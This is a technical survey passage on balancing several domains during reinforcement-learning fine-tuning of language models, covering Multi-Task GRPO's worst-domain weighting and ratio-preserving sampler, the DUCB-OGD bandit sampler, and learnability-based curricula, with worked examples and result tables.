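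Other remedies change the prompt or the reward. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) adds a hint or the beginning of a solution to hard problems during training, which makes a correct rollout more likely. However, the model may learn to answer the prompt with the hint, which can differ considerably from answering it without one. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives programs partial credit equal to the fraction of tests they pass. Partial credit alone stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. It worked better as a warm-up before training on the all-or-nothing reward. Both remedies need extra material, such as worked solutions or separate tests, but a developer could write it by hand for a rare domain with 50 prompts.

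## Worst-domain weighting in group relative policy optimisation

Difficulty bins do not account for which domain a prompt comes from. Developers who have domain labels can apply group DRO to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) more directly, by giving the most weight to the domain where the model does worst. Ramesh and colleagues (2026) identified three obstacles: the GRPO loss does not measure performance, strict worst-case weighting soon excludes all domains but one, and zero-gradient prompts distort the weights before they take effect. Their method, Multi-Task GRPO, addresses each obstacle. All of their evidence comes from experiments with verifiable rewards. The domains in their main experiments, which they call tasks, have training sets of equal size, so the imbalance comes from difficulty, not frequency.

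### Why the weights must follow rewards

Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the GRPO objective for a prompt with G rollouts is

(ρ₁A₁ + … + ρ_G A_G) / G

A_i is the advantage of rollout i, and ρ_i is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The objective is zero for a zero-gradient prompt, whether all the answers are right or all are wrong. A domain where the model always fails can therefore have the same loss as one where it always succeeds.

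The problem also affects prompts with mixed results. Just after sampling, the model has not changed, so every ratio is 1 and the objective equals the mean advantage. That mean is always zero because GRPO subtracts the average reward. The objective moves away from zero only after an update changes the model. It then measures how far that update shifted probability towards the better rollouts, which is a poor indicator of accuracy.

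The DPO loss keeps falling as the model learns to separate the preferred answer from the rejected one, so it does not have this ambiguity. Group Robust Preference Optimization can therefore use it to find the worst domain. The ambiguity does affect Prompt-GDRO, whose bin weights Panaganti and colleagues compute from the GRPO loss plus a KL penalty.

Multi-Task GRPO trains the model with the GRPO loss but sets the domain weights by J_k, the average reward in domain k. These averages should include the zero-gradient prompts, whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of solving each prompt in one domain and a 95% chance in another. With eight answers per prompt, leaving out the zero-gradient prompts changes the average rewards to 15% and 85%, which shrinks the gap between the domains from 90 points to 70.

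### How strict weights collapse onto one domain

Ramesh and colleagues start from the aim of maximising the average reward while keeping the gap between any two domains below a limit ε. They relax this to

maximise over θ the minimum over z of z₁J₁ + … + z_K J_K + (ε/2)(|z₁ − 1/K| + … + |z_K − 1/K|)

where the weights z₁ to z_K are non-negative and add up to one. Moving a little weight from one domain to the worst one lowers the first part in proportion to the gap between their rewards, and raises the penalty in proportion to ε. The minimum therefore takes all the weight from domains whose reward is more than ε above the lowest and gives it to the worst domain. The others keep 1/K. For rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If ε is zero, the worst domain gets everything.

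Training approaches such weights in small steps. To keep them positive and their sum at one, Ramesh and colleagues give each domain an unrestricted number ξ_k, its logit, and compute the weights with the softmax function:

z_k = exp(ξ_k) / [exp(ξ₁) + … + exp(ξ_K)]

Raising ξ_k slightly raises z_k at the rate z_k(1 − z_k) and lowers every other weight z_i at the rate z_i z_k. The derivative of the weighted reward with respect to ξ_k is therefore z_k J_k minus z_k times the sum of all the z_i J_i. Writing J̄ for that sum, which is the weighted average reward, gives the update

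ξ_k ← ξ_k − η z_k (J_k − J̄)

with step size η. Domains below the average gain weight and those above it lose weight. For the same three rewards, starting from logits of zero and a step size of 1, J̄ is 0.433 and one step gives:

| Reward | z_k (J_k − J̄) | New logit | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.122 | −0.122 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | −0.011 | 0.011 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | −0.111 | 0.111 | 0.37 |

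One step does little harm, but if the rewards stay in the same order, the third domain eventually gets all the weight. The experiments use Adam to update the logits, which moves each one by roughly the learning rate of 0.025 per step as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. If two logits move in opposite directions at this rate, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of 100 in about 92 steps, and a full run has 720 steps.

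When Ramesh and colleagues tried the strict version (ε = 0) on three kinds of puzzle, the weight of the worst domain quickly approached one and stayed there until another domain became worse. Countdown, the domain with the best results, received almost no training after the early steps.

### Adding improvement to the score

Multi-Task GRPO replaces J_k in the update with

s_k = I_k + λJ_k

where I_k is the change in the domain's GRPO objective over one model update, and λ sets how much the reward level counts. For a small update, I_k is approximately the learning rate times the inner product of the update and the domain's own gradient. A domain that gains little from the current mixture, or loses by it, therefore gets more weight. The method also avoids computing a separate gradient for every domain.

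Suppose the three domains with rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 have improvements of 0.01, 0 and 0.15. With λ = 0.2, their scores are 0.17, 0.08 and 0.17, so weight moves to the second domain, which has stopped improving. With λ = 1.2, the scores are 0.97, 0.48 and 0.27, so the third domain gains the most weight. A large λ comes close to strict worst-domain training, while a small one gives more weight to domains that are improving slowly.

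If λ is too small, a domain the model has already mastered can get more weight than one it is still learning. At λ = 0.1, a domain with a reward of 1 and no improvement has a score of 0.10, while a domain with a reward of 0.2 and an improvement of 0.1 has a score of 0.12. The mastered domain gets more weight because its score is lower. The experiments use values of λ from 0.05 to 1.2, and developers would probably have to tune it for each mixture.

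Ramesh and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy that uses rewards alone and pulls the logits back towards zero at every step. On three domains, a strong pull roughly matched the improvement term's worst-domain accuracy and gave a higher average, mostly because of Countdown. On nine domains, the same strength gave lower worst-domain accuracy than an unweighted baseline. A weaker pull beat the baselines but not the improvement term at high λ. The improvement term therefore seems useful on the larger mixture, but its benefit on three domains is less clear.

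### Zero-gradient prompts undo the weights

If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts receive the same right-or-wrong reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that eight rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and so give no gradient, is 66% for p = 0.05 and 0.8% for p = 0.5. A domain's accuracy alone does not determine how many zero-gradient prompts it has. If the model always solves half of a domain's prompts and never solves the other half, its accuracy is 50% but none of the prompts contributes a gradient.

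Suppose two domains have equal weights, but 80% of the prompts in the first and 40% in the second are zero-gradient prompts. Out of 100 prompts, 50 from each domain, only 10 from the first and 30 from the second contribute. If their gradients have equal norms, the effective shares are 25% and 75%. The first domain may also be the weak one that the weights should help.

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, a common way to deal with zero-gradient prompts. The method samples more prompts than the batch needs, discards those with an accuracy of 0 or 1, and continues until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful prompts constant even as more prompts reach an accuracy of 1. It does not restore the domain weights, because the replacements pass through the same filter. In the example, the full batch would still be 25% from one domain and 75% from the other.

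Filtering also changes which prompts the model trains on within each domain. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling discards most very hard and very easy prompts and so concentrates training on a narrow band of medium difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of a domain's prompts 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. With eight rollouts per prompt, 93% of the prompts that pass the filter come from the easier half. Giving the domain its full share of the batch would not change this proportion.

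*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also objects that filtering discourages mistakes on hard prompts more than it reinforces rare successes, because it increases the average size of the advantage by a greater factor for wrong answers than for right ones. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 5%, the factors are about 3.3 for wrong answers and 1 for right answers. But filtering also raises the proportion of right answers in the batch from 5% to 15%. The advantages for each prompt still add up to zero, so the total push towards right answers equals the push away from wrong ones, and the objection seems weaker than the two factors suggest.

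### The ratio-preserving sampler

The remedy in Multi-Task GRPO is to apply the domain weights after filtering. For a batch of B prompts, its sampler works as follows:

1. Draw a target number of prompts for each domain according to the weights z.
2. Multiply each weight by 1 / (1 − f_k), where f_k is the domain's recent rate of zero-gradient prompts, up to a maximum factor of 5. Rescale the results to add up to one.
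3. Draw 3B prompts in these proportions, generate their rollouts, and discard the zero-gradient prompts.
4. If a domain is short of its target, draw another 3B prompts, mostly from the domains with the largest shortfalls.
5. Stop when every domain has reached its target or the limit on extra rounds runs out. Discard the surplus, or use it to fill any places still empty.

In the example with filter rates of 80% and 40%, the factors are 5 and 1.67, so the sampler draws 75% of the prompts from the first domain and 25% from the second. After filtering, the two domains contribute equal numbers of prompts. The sampler does not correct for differences in gradient length between domains, which Wu and colleagues found can be large.

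Getting one useful prompt from domain k requires sampling 1 / (1 − f_k) prompts on average. A batch of 32 useful prompts with equal shares would need 80 prompts from the first domain and 27 from the second, a total of 107. Dynamic sampling would need about 80 to fill the same batch, but would not preserve the ratio, and ordinary GRPO would sample only 32. With 72 rollouts per prompt, as in the three-domain experiment, the 107 prompts require about 7,700 rollouts, of which training uses 2,304. The actual sampler would often generate more because it draws 96 prompts in every round.

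Counting training steps hides this cost. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that published step counts for dynamic sampling leave out the extra sampling steps, which may be five times as numerous. It also calculates how many rollouts a prompt needs, drawn one at a time, before both a right and a wrong answer appear:

1 / [p(1 − p)] − 1

This is 3 for a success rate of 50% and 20 for a success rate of 5%.

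In the three-domain experiment, Multi-Task GRPO took 727 seconds per step, 10.2% more than dynamic sampling. It needed up to about 2.25 rounds of generation as more prompts dropped out, whereas dynamic sampling needed one. Its overhead was therefore probably larger in rollouts than in time.

Another drawback for a rare domain is that its prompts may be repeated many times. The sampler draws prompts by weight, so the domain's share of the dataset no longer affects its share of the gradient. Suppose a domain has 120 prompts, the size of the ranking domain in *GoLongRL*, and gets 40% of a batch of 256. If 80% of its prompts drop out, the sampler needs 512 draws from it and goes through the domain more than four times in one step. Ramesh and colleagues did not test a mixture with such a small domain.

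### Results on three domains

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, Zebra and ARC puzzles of medium difficulty. A Zebra puzzle gives clues about which person or object has which property. In an ARC puzzle, from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the model sees three examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new case. These puzzles are unrelated to the multiple-choice ARC questions in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1.

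The four baselines were ordinary GRPO, DAPO with equal domain weights, and a version of each with a self-evolving curriculum, which favours domains with larger absolute advantages. Multi-Task GRPO had the highest worst-domain accuracy, 58.8% at λ = 0.25, compared with 52.6% for DAPO and 30.3% for GRPO. Its average accuracy was also higher than that of the baselines. Setting λ to 0.2 gave a slightly better average than 0.25 but a lower worst-domain accuracy.

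An ablation shows where the gain came from:

| Version | Worst-domain accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Ratio-preserving sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

DAPO accounts for 22.3 points of the 28.5-point gain over GRPO by replacing zero-gradient prompts and loosening the clipping rule, neither of which involves worst-domain weighting. Preserving equal ratios adds 2.0 points, and the adaptive weights add another 4.2. Each puzzle type had 200 test questions, so an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gains over DAPO are therefore plausible but much less certain than the gain over GRPO.

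Adaptive weights without the sampler raised the minimum by 11.6 points but lowered the average by 8.1, which was a poor trade-off. ARC received an average weight of about 80% but supplied only about 45% of the prompts that survived filtering. In another test, Ramesh and colleagues kept the filtering and resampling but removed the constraint on the ratios. ARC's average weight rose from 43% to 63%, while its share of the batch fell from 43% to 36%. The increase in weight therefore only partly made up for the lost prompts. ARC accuracy fell only from 64.8% to 62.4%.

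The method also saved time. After 80 hours on the same two processors, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-domain accuracy | Hours to a 40% minimum | Hours to a 50% minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 53.7% | 34.5% | Not reached | Not reached |
| DAPO | 59.4% | 43.2% | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 60.6% | 53.6% | 17.6 | 38.6 |

This comparison accounts for the extra rollouts, so it is better evidence of efficiency than a count of training steps. Accuracy on Zebra was higher than on Countdown at first but fell behind after about 50 steps, and Multi-Task GRPO then moved weight from Countdown to Zebra. DAPO kept training heavily on Countdown even after the model had become good at it.

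### Nine domains and larger models

The second experiment treated the easy, medium and hard versions of the three puzzles as nine domains. At λ = 1.2, Multi-Task GRPO reached a worst-domain accuracy of 46.3%, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. The hard Zebra puzzles were the worst domain.

Raising λ improved the minimum but lowered the average. At λ = 0.1 and 0.3, the model was more accurate than DAPO on hard puzzles and less accurate on easy ones. At higher values, the gains were concentrated in the worst domain, and the average relative change over all nine domains fell. A developer who wants progress on several weak domains may therefore prefer a small λ, even though it gives a lower minimum.

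This experiment used a more lenient filter, which kept a prompt if its rewards differed for any reason, including format. If all eight answers are wrong but four have the right format, those four get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if four answers were correct. The sampler could therefore fill a hard domain's share with prompts that teach only the format.

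The third experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps on MATH, ARC puzzles, and chemistry and physics questions from SciKnowEval. ARC was the worst domain. Its accuracy was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO, 33.1% with Multi-Task GRPO at λ = 0.05, and 37.6% at λ = 0.2. The 12.6-point gain over DAPO at λ = 0.2 was the largest in any of the experiments. DAPO took 13.3 hours to reach its final worst-domain accuracy, which Multi-Task GRPO reached in 5.5 hours. The higher λ again lowered average accuracy.

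Ramesh and colleagues also trained OLMo-3 7B on biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. Multi-Task GRPO had the highest worst-domain accuracy, at 45.8%. Because several baselines got worse later in training, Ramesh and colleagues compared each method at the step where its worst-domain accuracy was highest. Multi-Task GRPO did not get worse, so a comparison at the final step would have favoured it more.

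### A less favourable independent test

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, used Multi-Task GRPO as a baseline for a method of combining several rewards. They trained three models on equal numbers of prompts from mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. A program checked the mathematics and code, while a language model judged the writing against a list of criteria, and a reward model scored it as well. Every domain also had a reward for keeping answers short. The scores on separate benchmarks were:

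| Model and method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 41.6 | 59.3 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Multi-Task GRPO | 40.4 | 57.3 | 66.9 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 45.7 | 61.6 | 70.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Multi-Task GRPO | 45.5 | 62.7 | 69.1 | 63.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B, GRPO | 50.9 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B, Multi-Task GRPO | 54.8 | 54.4 | 57.9 | 61.6 |

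The lowest score fell by 1.2 points on the smaller Qwen model and 0.2 on the larger one, and rose by 3.5 on OLMo. By comparison, the gains on puzzles were much larger, at 16 to 28 points.

The different set-up probably explains some of this. The reward for short answers gives rollouts different scores even when all are correct, so zero-gradient prompts should be less common and the sampler has less to correct. The GRPO baseline also excluded prompts whose rollouts all had the same score. Leng and colleagues used λ = 0.3 throughout, whereas Ramesh and colleagues tried several values. More fundamentally, the share of writing criteria an answer meets and the percentage of correct mathematics answers are different quantities, so the domain with the lowest reward in training may not have the lowest benchmark score.

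Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) later compared several samplers in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, but they tested only an approximation of the weighting rule, without the filter.

### Joint or sequential training

Developers can also train on one domain after another, which avoids dividing each batch among domains. In the nine-domain experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained on one family of puzzles at a time, for 240 steps each, in two orders, with both GRPO and DAPO. The best of these runs reached a worst-domain accuracy of 41.1%, compared with 46.3% for Multi-Task GRPO. Accuracy on earlier puzzles fell when training moved to the next family, and the results depended on the order of the families.

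Joint training with DAPO reached about 40%, slightly less than the best sequential run, so this result does not show that joint training is better in itself. The advantage of Multi-Task GRPO came from its weighting and sampler.

Cai and colleagues also found that sequential training can make a model forget earlier skills. They observed a second effect, which they call rigidity, where training on one domain limits what the model later gains from another. The developers of MiniMax-M2 chose joint training for similar reasons. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes several stages that each mix reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general prompts, in proportions that change from stage to stage.

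*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) defends training on one domain at a time. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training answers, so useful old behaviour keeps appearing and earning rewards, unlike in supervised training on a fixed new dataset. Training moves from general domains to specialised ones so that generic behaviour does not overwrite special skills. The paper accepts that forgetting may still occur when rewards conflict on similar prompts, for example if one domain rewards brevity and another detailed reasoning.

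The choice between training on domains in sequence and mixing them may depend on the domain. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a well-chosen sequence worked best for mathematics and could beat training on mathematics alone, while mixed training gave better results on science, logic and puzzles.

Joint training can reduce performance in some domains even when the batches are well balanced. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) compared joint GRPO on four domains with a separate run for each. The jointly trained Qwen3-4B did clearly worse than the single-domain models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in code. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) also found that a jointly trained model did worse in mathematics than one trained only on mathematics. However, *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference between domains such as mathematics, coding and science,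 and some mutual benefit among the most reasoning-intensive ones. Interference may therefore depend on which domains are in the mixture. Where it is strong, changing the domain weights may only shift the drop in performance from one domain to another.

### The need for comparable rewards

Multi-Task GRPO compares average rewards between domains, so a reward of 0.4 has to mean roughly the same thing in each. The percentage of correct answers is fairly comparable in this way. Rewards learned from human preferences contain arbitrary constants, which could make the worst domain look like the best. These constants do not affect the GRPO advantages, so the error would not be visible in the model's updates. Ramesh and colleagues limit their claims to verifiable rewards and leave other domains for future work.

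Errors in verifiable rewards can also distort the domain weights. If 30% of the reference answers in a domain are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will still average a reward of about 0.7. The improvement term does not correct this, because once the model stops improving in that domain, I_k is close to zero and the domain gains weight relative to those that are still improving. The faulty key will mark every answer wrong for many of the remaining prompts, so the sampler will also generate more rollouts for that domain.

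For preference data, a developer could cancel the arbitrary constants in the rewards by replacing the average reward with a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a reward model scores the new model's answer above a fixed reference answer. But win rates are comparable between domains only if the reference answers are equally good in each, and a win rate of 60% may be close to the maximum in a domain where annotators often disagree.

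## Tracking a worst domain that changes during training

Weighting the worst domain correctly requires up-to-date losses, but a trainer usually measures them only for the domains in the current batch. If a step uses only code, the latest chemistry loss comes from an older version of the model. Zang and colleagues study this problem for what they call data sources, and propose a sampler that accounts for outdated measurements. They tested it on human preferences and verifiable rewards.

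### Choosing a domain with outdated information

Choosing the next domain is a bandit problem, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts and sees only the payout of the machine just played. The player can exploit what they know by playing the best machine so far, or explore by trying another that might pay more. Here the machines are domains and the payout is the loss, since the goal is to find the domain with the highest loss. Unlike a slot machine's average payout, a domain's loss changes as the model trains, even when it trains on other domains.

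Always sampling the domain with the highest recorded loss can miss a change in the worst domain. Suppose the last measured losses were 0.50 for code and 0.60 for chemistry. The rule will not sample code while the chemistry loss stays above 0.50, even if the code loss has risen to 0.80.

Re-evaluating old examples with the current model would keep their losses up to date. An earlier method did this, and Zang and colleagues estimate that it adds 0.36 seconds per stored item to a training step of about 21 seconds. If the store grew by one item per step, then after about 60 steps re-evaluation would take longer than the rest of the training step.

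### How DUCB-OGD works

Zang and colleagues' method combines a discounted upper confidence bound (DUCB), which picks the domain, with online gradient descent (OGD), which updates the model on that domain. After sampling each domain once, DUCB-OGD repeats four steps:

1. Average each domain's past losses, giving a loss from s steps ago the weight β^s, where β is slightly below 1.
2. Add up the same weights to get N_k, the effective number of observations of domain k.
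3. Add a bonus of c/√N_k to the average.
4. Sample the domain with the highest sum and update the model.

While the sampler skips a domain, the domain's average stays the same because all its weights shrink by the same factor. But N_k falls, so the bonus grows until the sampler returns to the domain.

For example, let β = 0.9 and c = 0.3. The first two steps sampled code, with a loss of 0.50, and then chemistry, with a loss of 0.60. The effective numbers of observations are now 0.9 and 1. The next three steps might be:

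| Step | Code: average + bonus | Chemistry: average + bonus | Domain sampled | Loss observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.500 + 0.316 = 0.816 | 0.600 + 0.300 = 0.900 | Chemistry | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.500 + 0.333 = 0.833 | 0.558 + 0.218 = 0.776 | Code | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.616 + 0.228 = 0.844 | 0.558 + 0.229 = 0.787 | Code | – |

At step 4, code has the lower average but the larger bonus. Sampling it shows that its loss has risen, and at step 5 it also has the higher average.

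The theory sets c much higher than this:

c = 2C√(2α log H), with H = 1/(1 − β)

C is an upper limit on the loss, α controls the amount of exploration, and H is roughly the number of recent steps that the averages cover. For three domains and 1,000 steps, the recommended β gives H = 55. With C = α = 1, this makes c = 5.7. If one domain has a loss of 0.5 and the other two 0.3, the sampler would draw from the worst domain in about 40% of steps, not much more than the 33% under equal sampling.

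Unlike the basic algorithm, the version in the experiments adds random noise to the bonuses, so that one batch can mix several domains, and forces nearly equal sampling early in training. It also replaces the ordinary moving average with a double one, which responds faster to changes. The proofs cover the first two changes but not the double average.

### What the regret bound covers

Regret measures how much worse an algorithm does than the best fixed solution. Let θ_t be the model's parameters at step t, and θ* the parameters with the lowest possible worst-domain loss. Over T steps, the dynamic minimax regret is

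[sum over all steps of the largest L_k(θ_t)] − T × the largest L_k(θ*)

The worst domain may change from step to step. An older measure, pseudo-regret, sums each domain's losses over the whole run, then takes the largest total. If two domains have losses of 1 and 0 that swap at every step, each averages 0.5. Dynamic regret instead uses the worst-domain loss at each step, which is always 1 in this example.

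With K domains and T steps, the expected regret of DUCB-OGD grows at most in proportion to K^(1/4) T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average excess loss per step therefore scales as (K/T)^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The earlier method with re-evaluation has a regret bound of K^(1/2) T^(1/2), so halving its per-step bound takes four times as many steps.

Convergence is slower partly because of the learning rate. Larger updates improve the model faster but also make recorded losses outdated sooner. The theorem therefore uses a learning rate proportional to K^(−1/4) T^(−3/4) instead of the usual T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, this learning rate is about seven times smaller than usual for three domains and 1,000 steps.

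The theorem assumes that every domain's loss is convex in the parameters, which is false for language models. It also assumes a limit on how fast the losses can change. In the DPO experiments, a domain's smoothed loss changed by as much as 0.17 between consecutive steps, a large jump for a loss that starts at 0.69.

Even in the convex case, the guarantee covers an average of the parameters over the run, not the final model. Zang and colleagues allow later steps to count more, but the first step still gets at least 37% of the weight of the last. Developers normally release a single checkpoint from late in training, and the experiments test the final checkpoint.

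### How often the worst domain changes

Zang and colleagues counted how often the identity of the worst domain changed in their training runs. They defined it as the domain with the highest smoothed loss, or the lowest smoothed reward in GRPO:

| Training | Mean switches per 1,000 steps | Range across experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41 | 3–124 |
| DPO | 31 | 13–53 |
| GRPO | 20 | 0–32 |

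In DPO the worst domain therefore changed about once every 32 steps. Some of these switches may be noise, because two domains with nearly equal losses can swap places when one gets a hard batch. Worst-domain training also tends to equalise the losses, which makes such switches more likely. At least one GRPO run had no switches, so fixed weights could have targeted its worst domain throughout.

The change was larger in one GRPO run, where the model at first earned higher rewards on ARC puzzles than on Countdown but later earned lower ones. DUCB moved towards ARC soon afterwards. Exp3, a bandit algorithm whose weights depend on accumulated results, kept favouring Countdown for longer. If one domain is worse by 0.2 for 100 steps, the accumulated totals become equal again only after another 100 steps with the opposite gap. Group Robust Preference Optimization also accumulates past losses in its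 weights, so it should respond slowly too.

### Results on human preferences

The DPO experiments used three domains of the human-annotated HelpSteer3 data: code, multilingual, and science and engineering. Each model trained on 16,000 samples. DUCB used the ordinary DPO loss. Several of the other methods used excess loss, which requires reference losses. AutoMixAlign (AMA) trains a specialist model for each domain to supply these references. Its AMA-R version reweights the domains and its AMA-S version resamples them. Exp3 and the fixed weights used cheaper references from 100 steps of uniform sampling. The accuracies on test pairs were:

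| Sampler | Qwen2.5-3B, worst domain | Qwen2.5-3B, average | Llama 3.2 3B, worst domain | Llama 3.2 3B, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weights | 75.00% | 80.57% | 80.24% | 81.75% |
| Uniform | 76.76% | 80.53% | 73.79% | 81.06% |
| Exp3 | 77.78% | 79.98% | 71.37% | 79.94% |
| AMA-R | 78.19% | 79.45% | 74.22% | 78.00% |
| AMA-S | 80.25% | 82.35% | 77.37% | 80.48% |
| DUCB | 79.33% | 81.59% | 77.42% | 81.88% |

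DUCB improves on uniform sampling for both models without lowering the average. AMA-S is better than DUCB on Qwen and practically equal to it on Llama's worst domain, but requires three specialist models. Fixed weights give the highest worst-domain accuracy on Llama, 2.8 points above DUCB, but the lowest on Qwen. Tracking a changing worst domain therefore does not always beat a good fixed mixture, though a developer would not know in advance which fixed mixture is good.

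Error bars on accuracy are available only for uniform sampling and DUCB on Qwen, with three runs each. Mean worst-domain accuracy was 76.76% for uniform sampling (standard deviation 1.65 points) and 79.33% for DUCB (standard deviation 0.62 points). DUCB had higher worst-domain accuracy in all three matched comparisons, by an average of 2.57 points (standard deviation 1.04). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from about 0 to 5 points.

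The Llama results are less certain. Four of the six worst-domain scores, including those for uniform sampling, DUCB and fixed weights, are exact multiples of 1/248, which suggests a test set of 248 pairs. If so, DUCB ordered nine more pairs correctly than uniform sampling, and fixed weights ordered seven more than DUCB. An accuracy of 77% on 248 pairs has a standard error of 2.7 points, or about seven pairs.

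Uniform sampling draws equally from each domain, so it already corrects for their different sizes. DUCB's gains over uniform sampling therefore measure what tracking the worst domain adds to balanced sampling, not how much DUCB would gain over sampling in proportion to each domain's share of the data.

DUCB added almost nothing to training time. A step took 21.94 seconds with DUCB and 21.90 with uniform sampling, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

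### Results with verifiable rewards

For GRPO, Zang and colleagues replaced the loss with the reward and trained small models on ARC, Countdown and Zebra puzzles. One baseline combined Exp3 with the improvement signal from Multi-Task GRPO but left out the ratio-preserving sampler. Another, DUMP, looks for the domain with the strongest learning signal instead of the lowest reward. Worst-domain and average accuracy were:

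| Sampler | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 14.73% / 23.01% | 18.89% / 28.98% | 10.79% / 21.87% |
| Exp3, reward only | 16.01% / 22.82% | 21.70% / 29.75% | 11.13% / 22.70% |
| Exp3, reward and improvement | 16.30% / 23.23% | 20.91% / 28.78% | 11.01% / 18.19% |
| DUMP | 13.83% / 22.61% | 19.45% / 29.70% | 11.58% / 23.88% |
| DUCB | 16.53% / 22.88% | 21.81% / 28.74% | 15.40% / 25.07% |

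On Qwen2.5-0.5B, DUCB's worst-domain accuracy is 1.80 points above uniform sampling but only 0.23 above Exp3 with the improvement signal. Its average accuracy is slightly below both. On the larger Qwen model, DUCB leads the reward-only Exp3 by 0.11 points. These results have no error bars, and such small gaps over Exp3 are not evidence that DUCB is better. DUCB has a clear lead only on Llama, where it is 3.8 points above the next-best sampler.

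DUCB also had the highest or joint-highest minimum for four models on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions that Zang and colleagues divided into four domains. On GLM4-9B, the minimum was 77.91% with uniform sampling and 84.88% with DUCB. These percentages match 67/86 and 73/86, so the gain may be six questions out of 86.

### Sampling the most learnable domain

Some samplers favour the domain from which the model can currently learn most, which need not be the worst one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, measure this by the average absolute advantage. If the model solves every prompt in a domain with probability p and rewards are 1 or 0, this average is

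2√(p(1 − p))

The score peaks at 1 when the success rate is 50% and falls to 0.44 at both 5% and 95%. A domain that the model almost always fails therefore gets the same score as one it has nearly mastered, whereas a worst-domain sampler would treat the two very differently.

The curriculum keeps a moving average of the score for each domain and samples domains with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the average divided by a temperature. Chen and colleagues tested it on Countdown, Zebra and ARC puzzles with Qwen2.5-3B, treating each combination of puzzle type and difficulty as a separate domain. On puzzles harder than those in training, accuracy changed as follows:

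| Puzzle | Random sampling | Self-evolving curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Zebra | 25.4% | 31.2% |
| ARC | 25.1% | 32.7% |

Worst-domain accuracy rose by 6.1 points, even though the method is not designed to raise it. The puzzles the model was weak on were probably at a difficulty it could learn from.

*DUMP* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score and adds a bonus for domains with few samples. At the default temperature of 0.1 and without the bonus, a domain with a 50% success rate would be about 280 times as likely to supply the next prompt as one with a 5% success rate. Wang, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a small advantage may mean the domain is too hard, rather than that the model has mastered it.

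The bonus does little to get a neglected domain sampled again, because it depends on the total number of samples since the start of training. If a domain stays at 300 samples while the total grows from 10,000 to 100,000, its bonus rises by only 12%. DUCB discounts old observations, so its bonus for a neglected domain grows much faster. With β = 0.98, skipping a domain for 100 steps makes its bonus 2.7 times as large.

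In one DUMP experiment, GSM8K supplied 7,473 of the mathematics problems used for training, or 90%, and four periods of the AIME competition supplied 124 to 283 each. A correct answer scored 2 and a wrong one −1.5. The lowest average score of any domain rose from −1.50 to −1.27, while GSM8K's average fell only from 1.50 to 1.47. Two of the four AIME domains improved and two did not change. In another experiment, on 15 logic domains, the paper reports that the average score rose from 0.90 to 1.17, but its scores for the individual domains average 1.02 with DUMP, so the gain was about 0.12.

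Following the learning signal can also create a feedback loop, because a domain may have a weak signal only because the model has rarely trained on it, and the weak signal then keeps it rarely sampled. In *FEAST*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rare sampling makes each example less useful. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Sokoban, Mastermind and Countdown, either with equal shares or with one domain cut to about 8% of the prompts. They compared the models after the same 256 prompts from that domain, which took 24 updates with equal shares and 104 with the small share. With the small share, accuracy was 9.8 points lower on Sokoban, 18.4 lower on Mastermind and 2.0 lower on Countdown.

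After 512 prompts, all three rarely sampled domains scored zero. This may reflect not just inefficient learning but also damage from long training on the other domains, such as the loss of a valid answer format. Either way, the result supports guaranteeing each domain a minimum share of training over neglecting a domain and returning to it later. Zhu and colleagues reserve rollouts for each cluster of prompts that their sampler selects, so prompts from other clusters cannot use them up.

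*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate computer interfaces, provides a floor more simply, by having part of each batch follow the domain shares of the training data. The rest of the batch comes from domains with low recent success rates. If there are too few recent results to identify weak domains reliably, the whole batch follows the original shares.

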